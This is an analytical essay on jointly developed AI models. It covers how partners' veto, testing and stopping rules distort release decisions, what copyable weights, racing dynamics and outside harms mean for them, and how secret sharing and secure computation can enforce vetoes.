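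A group may even refuse a free trial that would instantly show who gains from a project. Suppose three partners vote by majority. If they continue, each has a 40% chance of earning 1.3 and otherwise earns nothing. If they stop, each earns 1. When the trial shows that exactly two gain, those two outvote the third and continue, which earns the group 2.6 instead of 3. This happens often enough that the trial is worth −0.058 to the group, so the partners reject it. If they could commit to continuing only when all three gain, the trial would be worth +0.058.

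Strulovici's remedy is a voting rule in which the number of votes needed to continue rises on a schedule fixed at the start, because a worthwhile project should have produced more winners as time passes. In theory, a suitable schedule gives the best result for the group. Freer, Martinelli and Wang (2020), in *Collective experimentation*, tested a simple version of the problem in a laboratory. The rule that was optimal in theory barred participants from voting partway through, but ordinary majority voting led to better results. This is a reason to be cautious about contracts that forbid partners to reconsider.

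The prediction that projects stop too early is also weaker for safety than for sales. If both partners gain or lose together, neither has to worry that the other will vote against its interests. Strulovici also finds that when a project's news consists of setbacks, such as accidents, a group may stop either too early or too late. Fear of losing control therefore matters most when partners disagree about whose products will benefit.

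Stopping too early can be harder to correct than continuing too long, because a stopped project produces no new evidence. *Why Good Experience Can End Joint Activity* (Zhang, 2026) describes how learning about a partner's motives can end an activity that would still benefit both people on average. Waiting may not revive the activity, but information from outside it can. Zhang based the model's figures on couples' diaries, so the model is at best an analogy for companies. Co-developers that halted training could still get outside evidence from the results of similar AI models.

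### Who can end the search for evidence?

Partners may also disagree about how much testing to do before a release. *Collective Sampling* (Zhou, 2023) models a group that pays for a stream of public evidence and decides when it has seen enough. Zhou finds that the group learns too little if any member can end the search, and may learn too much if all members must agree to end it. The problem gets worse as the members' interests diverge.

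Joint projects can both run too long and stop too early in the earlier case, where A loses 0.8 and B loses 3 if an unsafe model is released, and both must consent to a release. The partners now run tests of the same kind, one test at a time. Both can see the results, and each partner loses 0.08 per test.

A would stop after one test and release the model if it passed. B would stop after one fail, but would want passes to outnumber fails by two before a release. If either partner can end the testing, A ends it after the first pass. B then agrees to release the model, because *p* is 0.8 and release is worth 0.20 to B. The partners together expect 0.26. If both must agree to end the testing, they follow B's plan and together expect 0.39, which is the best they can do.

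Suppose A pays 0.13 for each test and B pays only 0.03, perhaps because A supplies the computing power. B will want to continue testing until passes outnumber fails by three or fails outnumber passes by two.

| Cost of each test | Either can end testing | Both must agree to end testing | Best joint plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 each | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 0.13 for A, 0.03 for B | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.39 |

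With unequal costs, the partners test too much if both must agree to stop. Partner A expects to lose 0.04 overall, so it would rather not have started. Sharing the costs equally removes the problem without changing who can end testing.

Zhou also finds that sharing control makes further evidence less valuable to each member, because the others help decide how long the search lasts. The group would therefore search for longer than any member would alone only if the members failed to coordinate. Giving more groups of members the power to end the search usually reduces learning. Requiring a chair's consent, as well as a majority, to end the search would usually increase it.

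Partners can also wait too long when the evidence concerns who will benefit, as the two factions do in Ginzburg's model. Suppose the project costs each faction 0.3 and gives a benefit of 1 to only one of them, with a 60% chance that it is A and a 40% chance that it is B. Each month, the beneficiary's identity has a 20% chance of becoming public if it is A and a 2% chance if it is B. The longer they wait without news, the more likely it is that B will benefit.

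The factions should approve the project immediately, because it is worth 0.4 to them together. A is ready to approve it, but B prefers to wait until A is about to withdraw its support. That happens after 7 months, when A's chance of benefiting has fallen to 30%. By then there is a 50% chance that news has arrived and the losing faction has blocked the project. The delay therefore halves the project's expected value, even ignoring any other loss from waiting.

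A deadline that forced an immediate vote would avoid this loss, because B would vote in favour: approval is worth 0.10 to it, and rejection is worth nothing. Ginzburg also finds that a more expensive project can be more likely to be approved. If each faction had to pay 0.4, A would withdraw its support after only 4.5 months, so B would agree sooner and the chance of approval would rise to 61%.

Ginzburg's committee learns for too long, and Strulovici's stops learning too early. The two results are compatible because Ginzburg's committee has to postpone the project to learn more, while Strulovici's has to run it. In both cases, worthwhile projects are lost. A partnership that waits to see whose products will benefit from a model may never release it, and one that releases it may withdraw it too soon.

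Members of a large group could agree in advance how much evidence they need before deciding. Bhatt, Gehrlein and Valkanova (*Optimal Dynamic Majority-Quorum Rules*, 2026) designed a rule for elections in which ballots arrive gradually. Voting ends once the leading option is sufficiently likely to be the majority's choice, and the required confidence falls as the deadline approaches. They applied the rule to past votes on Polkadot, a blockchain network whose members vote on how to run it. With a 2% error tolerance, the median vote would have ended on day 11 of a 28-day period, 15 days earlier than under the existing rule. Fewer than 2% of the votes would have ended with a different result from the one at the deadline.

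A similar rule could stop safety tests once the probability that a model is safe becomes high or low enough. However, Polkadot's votes express preferences, so a full count shows what the majority wants. Co-developers can run out of tests and still not know whether their model is safe. They may therefore want to keep the required confidence high as the release date approaches, and halt by default if they don't reach it.

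### Evidence from drug development

Drug development is useful for studying these errors because companies test each drug in stages and can abandon it after any stage. Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, studied 235 cancer drug candidates that entered clinical trials between 1990 and 2002. They compared established companies with early-stage companies that hadn't yet developed a successful drug.

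Phase I trials mainly test a drug's safety in a small number of patients, and Phase II trials look for signs that it works. The early-stage companies were more likely to move a drug from Phase I to Phase II. But their drugs had much less promising Phase II results and were less likely to reach Phase III or win approval from the US Food and Drug Administration.

A lower standard for continuing would explain both findings. Suppose each company's drugs have chances of success spread evenly between 0 and 60%. A company that continues only with drugs above 30% will advance half of them, with an average chance of success of 45%. A company that continues with every drug above 10% will advance 83% of them, with an average chance of 35%.

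Worse drugs would explain early-stage companies' poor results in Phase II, but not why they advanced more drugs from Phase I. Guedj and Scharfstein conclude that managers with only one viable drug are reluctant to drop it, even when dropping it would be better for shareholders. The pattern was stronger in early-stage companies with large cash reserves, which fits this explanation because their managers don't have to persuade new investors to fund another trial of a weak drug.

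These drugs came from individual companies, so the study doesn't show how partners decide together. Evidence on licensed drugs is mixed. *A breath of fresh air* (2009) cites work by Danzon and colleagues in which licensing made a drug more likely to succeed, and studies by Pisano and by Guedj in which licensed drugs did worse than drugs developed in-house. A licensee may add skills that the developer lacks, but a developer may keep its best drugs and license out the rest. Co-developers face the same uncertainty when a partner brings them a half-finished model.

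Surveys of alliances offer only indirect evidence. Minehart and Neeman cite a 1988 study by Harrigan in which fewer than half of cooperative alliances counted as successes for all their parent companies. A project can disappoint a parent company because the partners continued too long or stopped too early, or because it was never promising.

The difference between companies with one project and companies with many is probably the most useful finding for AI models. A laboratory whose future depends on a single model may be reluctant to abandon it, like an early-stage drug company, while a large cloud company with several models may find it easier to abandon one. If they develop a model together and either can stop the project, the cloud company will probably decide when it ends. If both must agree to stop, the laboratory's reluctance could keep the project going.

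The drug evidence may understate the problem for AI, because regulators require drug companies to complete trials before selling a drug, while AI co-developers may have no outside body to stop a weak model after each stage. But an AI developer can often reuse its code, data and staff for another model, so its managers may lose less by giving one up than the managers of a company with a single drug would.

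### What prolongs a project and what cuts it short

Most of these forces affect the project itself, but some affect the tests or the release date. The table shows their usual effects.

| Force | Usual effect | When it is weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Each partner waits for the other to concede | Prolongs training if training is the default | Neither gains much by holding out |
| A partner hides bad news | Prolongs the project | The informed partner can earn more elsewhere |
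| Managers depend on a single project | Prolongs the project | A partner with other projects can stop it |
| Partners fear losing control | Cuts the project short | They gain or lose together |
| Either partner can end testing | Cuts testing short | They have similar stakes |
| All partners must agree to end testing | Can prolong testing | They share its costs fairly |
| Partners wait to learn who benefits | Delays or prevents a release | They face an early deadline |

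Less testing doesn't necessarily mean a shorter project. In the example with different stakes, A stops testing early because it wants to release the model. A contract that lets either partner stop either training or testing could lead to opposite mistakes. B might stop training a useful model because it fears only A will benefit, or A might stop testing an unsafe one because B would bear most of the harm.

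## What changes when the shared asset is a model that can be copied?

The power to stop a project is worth having only if the other partner can't carry on alone. A co-developer of a model often can carry on alone, because a copy of the weights works as well as the original, whereas two owners of a restaurant have only one restaurant between them.

The theorems on dissolving partnerships apply to a shared model only if one partner keeps the sole copy. The partners could instead each keep a copy, or one of them could publish the weights.

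| After the separation | Who can halt the model | Who can retrain it | Who can release it | Can the partners reverse the step? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One partner keeps the only copy | That partner | That partner | That partner | Yes, until it releases the weights |
| Both keep copies | Only both together | Each partner, but only its own version | Either partner | Only if both can trust that a partner has deleted its copy |
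| The weights are public | Nobody | Anyone | Anyone | No |

Letting only one partner keep the model still requires trust, because the departing partner can delete its copy while the other watches but can't prove that it never made another. If both keep copies, a repair to one doesn't fix the other, so a partner that finds a fault after the separation still has to persuade its former partner to act.

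Copying can also make a separation easier. In an earlier example, the partners could earn 0.5 and 0.8 as sole owners, so the second should take over and compensate the first. If they each keep a copy and the two versions don't compete, they earn 1.3 together and owe each other nothing. If competition reduces what each version earns by a fraction *d*, two copies are still better for the partners as long as 1.3(1 − *d*) is more than 0.8, so *d* must be below about 38%. A licence can achieve something similar without joint ownership, as with Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models.

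Giving each partner a copy of the model works well when the partners disagree about whose products it should serve, but much less well when they disagree about safety, because each partner can then release the model alone.

A partner also can't remove its contribution from the other's copy. Training adds together the effects of many examples. *AI's data scarcity problem can be solved through existing techniques*, a position paper from OpenMined, compares this to adding 1 and 6 to get 7, which could equally have come from 2 and 5. The paper describes making a trained model forget particular data as an unsolved problem. A partner that supplied half the data may therefore leave with nothing while its data continues to improve a model it objects to.

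### A jointly built model that one company published

Several organisations built the image generator Stable Diffusion. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, Patrick Esser of the company Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich led the work, with support from Stability AI's team and two research communities.

In October 2022, Runway published version 1.5 of Stable Diffusion on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Stability AI called this a leak of its intellectual property and asked the site to take the model down. In *Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face employee julien-c publicly flagged the model and wrote that the site didn't know what agreement, if any, the two companies had. Runway's chief executive replied that there had been no breach and thanked Stability AI for "the compute donation". Stability AI then withdrew its request.

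The exchange doesn't show whether Stability AI had a right to stop the release. But people were already downloading the model while the companies argued, so even a successful request would have come too late to keep it private.

Runway couldn't undo the release either. It removed the model in August 2024, almost two years later. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Stanford researchers had identified this version as the most popular model for generating explicit imagery. One of them had called for withdrawing models that could still produce images of child abuse. Runway described the removal as a planned retirement of models it no longer maintained. In November 2025, a copy uploaded by other users was still available on Hugging Face, with a download count of 2.36 million.

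### How much a veto is worth

In the earlier example, A loses 0.8 and B loses 3 from an unsafe release, and both partners can see both test results. If A has its own copy, it can ignore B's veto and also release the model after one pass and one fail, because it expects to gain 0.10 by doing so. The joint value then falls from 0.564 to 0.276. If A lost as much as B from an unsafe release, it would have no reason to use its copy this way.

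A contract could penalise A for releasing the model without consent, but the expected penalty would have to exceed 0.10. If the penalty is 0.5 and B has a 10% chance of enforcing it, A faces an expected penalty of only 0.05 and would release the model anyway. Enforcement could be this unlikely if the weights appeared online anonymously and dozens of people at both organisations had access to them. Bluemke and colleagues point out a similar weakness in open licences. A developer may be able to sue somebody who breaks the terms, but this doesn't prevent the misuse, and the developer may never learn of it.

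A partner without a copy may still be able to build a replacement. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) measures this danger with an excludability ratio. The ratio is the computing power a participant would need to produce an equally good model, using what it learned from taking part, divided by the computing power needed to train the original. A low ratio means participants can easily do without the group.

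Suppose A and B trained a model together for 100, B vetoes its release, and A expects to earn 40 by releasing an equivalent one. If rebuilding would also cost 100, B's veto holds. But if A's staff know which methods worked and which failed, rebuilding might cost only 30. A would then gain 10 by rebuilding, so it would pay B no more than 30 for permission to release the original. If B objected on safety grounds, its veto would only delay a release, although B could use that time for more tests. The tests already done may be a poor guide to the new version, because retraining from scratch can introduce different faults.

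How easily a partner can rebuild the model depends on what each partner supplied. A cloud company's veto is stronger if nobody else can provide enough computers. A laboratory's veto is stronger if only its researchers know how to train the model, but the laboratory loses that advantage if they move to the cloud company.

Academic journals are a rough comparison. The preprint *Owning What Can Quit* (Cumming, 2026) studies 57 cases in which journal editors resigned together. A publisher usually owns the journal's name, but much of the journal's reputation depends on editors who can leave. In 19 cases, the owner had replaced an editor, and it never reversed that decision after the resignations. Editors seem to have more influence while they are still threatening to leave. At publisher-owned journals, editors who resigned were more likely to launch or announce a successor if a scholarly society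 supported the journal, although this result depends on two successors that were only planned.

Cumming draws a parallel with OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive and about 600 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. The threat was credible because Microsoft had offered them all jobs, and the chief executive returned within days. The journal evidence is descriptive, and Cumming discloses a past dispute with one of the publishers. Still, the evidence suggests that a partner worried about losing its researchers should ask who could employ them and supply their computers, as well as who owns the weights.

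### Harm to a former partner

The payments described earlier are based on the assumption that a partner stops caring what happens to the asset once it sells its share. But a new owner could use the model to take the seller's customers, or release an unsafe version that still carries the seller's name.

Philippe Jehiel, Benny Moldovanu and Ennio Stacchetti analysed sales in which one buyer's purchase can harm the others in a 1996 article, *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*. A country that fails to buy a weapon may face a neighbour that owns it, so the amount it will pay depends on who would get the weapon otherwise. They showed that a seller can collect money even from buyers that get nothing. If the harm is much larger than the weapon's value to any buyer, the seller does best to keep the weapon and collect payments for not selling it.

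Suppose a model is worth 5 to A as sole owner and 4 to B, and each would lose 7 if the other owned it. A would pay up to 12 to own the model rather than see B own it, and B would pay up to 11, so A would win an auction. But A's ownership gives the partners 5 − 7 = −2 in total, while shelving the model would give them 0. Both partners bid high because each fears the other's ownership, and a procedure that forces one of them to take over leaves them with a joint loss. Deadlock is better than a buyout here, even though both partners are eager to buy.

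A partner could also sell the model to an outside company. Suppose the company would pay A 5 for the model and its use would cause B a loss of 8. B could offer A 6 not to sell, and both would be better off than if the sale went ahead. This works for a single weapon that A agrees to keep, but it works badly for weights because A could take B's 6 and sell another copy a month later. B should pay only if the agreement covers every future copy and B would be able to detect a breach.

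### Harm to people outside the partnership

People outside the partnership can't bid for the model or pay the partners to halt it. In the running example, two passes leave a 5.9% chance that the model is unsafe, and release is worth 0.765 to the partners. Suppose the public would lose 20 from an unsafe release and gain nothing from a safe one. Its expected loss is then 1.18, so release is efficient for the partners but leaves the partners and the public worse off by 0.41 combined. Release after two passes makes society worse off whenever the public's loss from an unsafe model exceeds 13.

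Perfect information and perfect bargaining between the partners wouldn't correct this mistake, and would only help them carry out the wrong plan. Making the partners compensate the public could correct it, if victims could trace the harm to the partners and the partners could afford to pay. Published weights make both conditions harder to meet, because a stranger may have modified the model before it did any damage.

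Partners can also restrict copying too much. Suppose one version of a safe model would earn its owner 10, while two competing versions would earn 4 each and save customers a total of 5 through lower prices. The partners prefer one owner because 10 is more than the 8 they would earn from two versions, but two versions would be worth 13 to society once customers' savings are included. A separation that leaves both partners with copies can therefore be better for the public when the model is safe and worse when it isn't.

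### How a split can start a race

After a split, each partner has to consider what the other will do with its copy. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study this problem for two rival AI companies. Each chooses how fast to improve its technology, from a complete pause to full speed, and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than full speed. Whenever the leading company's technology is ahead of safety research, a disaster could permanently end both companies' profits.

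Each company's profit grows with its own capability and falls with its rival's. Development has no direct cost, and in the basic model each company can see the other's progress. Racing means developing at full speed, while pacing means keeping development level with safety, which eliminates the risk.

Suppose that racing raises a company's own profit by 20% a year and lowers its rival's by 10%. Safety advances at half of full speed, and the companies discount future profits at 30% a year. Their profits grow by 5% a year if both pace and by 10% if both race. Being ahead of safety brings the same yearly risk of disaster, however large the lead. The table gives each company's expected profits as a multiple of its current annual profit.

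| Yearly risk when ahead of safety | Both pace | Both race | Chance of disaster within ten years if both race | Which can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4.00 | 4.35 | 26% | Racing |
| 7% | 4.00 | 3.70 | 50% | Either |
| 12% | 4.00 | 3.13 | 70% | Pacing |

The middle row is the most troubling, because the companies may race even though both would be better off pacing. If one is slightly ahead and slows to the speed of safety, it gives up 10 percentage points of profit growth a year to avoid a 7% risk, which isn't worthwhile if its rival will keep racing. A company that is level or behind can't reduce the risk by slowing down alone, because the risk depends on whichever company is in front.

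Fudenberg and Koh give formulas for the boundaries between these cases. Let *α* be the growth that a company gets from its own racing, *β* the loss that its rival's racing causes, and *g* the speed of safety research as a fraction of full speed. Pacing can be an equilibrium if the risk is at least (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), and racing can be one if the risk is at most (1 − *g*)*α*. Here the boundaries are 5% and 10%. If the risk rises as the companies get further ahead of safety, a weighted measure of the risk replaces the constant rate. Faster safety research and greater patience both favour pacing.

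Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain because a company that improves its model internally can build a lead before its rival sees the result and responds. At the 7% risk, the companies can sustain pacing only if the rival sees the improvement within about two years. At the 12% risk, they can sustain it however long the delay is. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that independent evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay.

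Applying the race model to former partners is an inference, but a split can create the situation the race model describes. Partners who share one AI model and each hold a veto can agree on a pace, and neither can race without the other. If they separate and each keeps a copy, they start level, each can race alone, and they no longer see each other's work.

Fudenberg and Koh's model leaves out the harm a disaster would do to everyone else. In the 3% case, the companies race despite a 26% chance of disaster within ten years, because they stand to lose only their own future profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies that also counted society's losses would find it easier to pace. Their model also assumes that both companies know exactly how far safety research has progressed, which co-developers often dispute. It also assumes that neither company can speed up that research, although a partnership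 might do so by pooling its tests.

### Splitting the key

Engineers can try to make a veto effective by ensuring that no partner can use the model alone, for example by encrypting the weights and dividing the key. Suppose the key is 7, and a program draws the line 7 + 3*x*. It gives A the line's height at *x* = 1, which is 10, and gives B the height at *x* = 2, which is 13. Together they can reconstruct the line and find the key, which is its height at *x* = 0. A's number alone is compatible with every possible key. Real systems apply the same idea to very large numbers. *N-Parties Private Structure and Parameter Learning for Sum-Product Networks* (2025) describes the general version, *t*-out-of-*n* secret sharing, in which any *t* of the *n* holders can recover the secret.

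*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) discusses AI chips that would encrypt weights during training, so that nobody could deploy the model without a key. Several parties might have to authorise decryption together. The paper presents this as a way to delay or control deployment, but it wouldn't prevent misuse inside the organisation that trained the model. Once the partners decrypt the weights, whoever receives them can make copies that work without a key.

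### Splitting the computation

Secure multi-party computation lets partners run a model without putting the weights together. Suppose one weight is 7, with A holding 3 and B holding 4. To multiply an input of 5 by this weight, A calculates 15, B calculates 20, and they add the results to get 35. A large model repeats such steps billions of times, and the more complicated steps require the partners to exchange messages.

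This traffic is the method's main drawback. Bluemke and colleagues contrast the method with homomorphic encryption, which calculates directly on encrypted data and needs far more computing power but less communication. In 2023 they judged that the field still lacked the general-purpose software needed for widespread use. Many protocols also assume that participants are "honest-but-curious", meaning that they follow the rules while trying to learn each other's secrets. A partner determined to release a model might break the rules, and the protocol would then have to verify every step.

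Long and colleagues propose a method that uses fewer resources and gives each participant a different group of layers, as in the earlier example of Alice and Bob. To stop somebody from collecting the pieces one at a time, the system keeps changing them in ways that cancel out. For example, a model might multiply a number by 6 in one step and by 5 in the next, or by 30 in total. The system doubles the first multiplier and halves the second, making them 12 and 2.5. Later it triples the first and divides the second by three, making them 36 and about 0.83. The model still multiplies by 30 after each change, but somebody who combined the earlier 12 with the later 0.83 would get a model that multiplies by 10.

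The researchers tested the method on language models with 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters, which are tiny compared with the leading models. Changing the pieces every 30 seconds made the models 3% slower to respond and used 10% more memory. The method also added 1.6% to training time. This overhead is low, but it comes on top of the overhead of running a model in pieces across many participants. An attacker that tried to repair mismatched pieces needed at least 60% of the text required to train a model from scratch.

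The method is also a poor fit for two co-developers because it assumes that an attacker controls only a small fraction of the machines. If A always held half the layers, it would never need to collect mismatched pieces and could try to train a replacement for B's half.

Organisations already use a different technique, federated learning, in which each keeps its data on its own systems and they combine only what their models learn. *From Pilots to Production*, a 2026 paper on such projects, describes a deployment in which three laboratories exchange only model weights. This protects the data but gives each site access to the shared model, and the paper treats each site with that access as a leakage risk. Although federated learning is the most mature of these methods, it therefore does the least to protect a veto on release.

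Hiding a model's weights does not hide everything the model can do. *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that secure computation and protected hardware limit what operators see while a model is running, but not what the trained model may later disclose. A partner with unlimited access to the model's answers could use them to train an imitation.

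### Deadlocks that the technology creates

Dividing a key so that both partners' shares are necessary builds a rule into the software that release requires both partners' consent, and neither can evade it by copying a file. But the lock also prevents retraining, so an uncooperative partner can block a repair as well as a release. In the worked example, the partners would lose 0.30 if a repair were blocked after one pass and one fail. A lost share or a bankrupt partner could have the same effect without any disagreement.

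If the partners must also run the model together, each can halt it at any time, even after agreeing to release it. A contractual veto on release loses its force once the partner has consented. The power to halt the model is useful if one partner discovers a fault, but it also lets either partner demand a larger share of the income by threatening to shut down a profitable service.

A third holder would make these deadlocks less likely. Suppose each holder is available 99% of the time, and thieves have a 5% chance of stealing whatever any one holder has. If these events are independent, the arrangements compare as follows:

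| Arrangement | Who can use the model | Time available | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both partners have full copies | Either partner | 99.99% | 9.75% |
| Two shares, both necessary | Both partners together | 98.01% | 0.25% |
| Three shares, any two sufficient | Any two holders | 99.97% | 0.73% |

The arrangement with three shares is almost as reliable as separate copies and much more secure. But it gives the third holder a casting vote, since that holder can join either partner and overrule the other. Bluemke and colleagues describe a related difficulty, the recursive oversight problem, in which whoever supervises the partners also needs supervision.

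The technology can't determine who should have this power. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, lists as open questions how to enforce collective decisions about training and how to divide power among the people affected. Co-developers can, however, build in different rules for different steps, such as letting either partner switch off a hosted service but requiring both partners' shares to export the weights.
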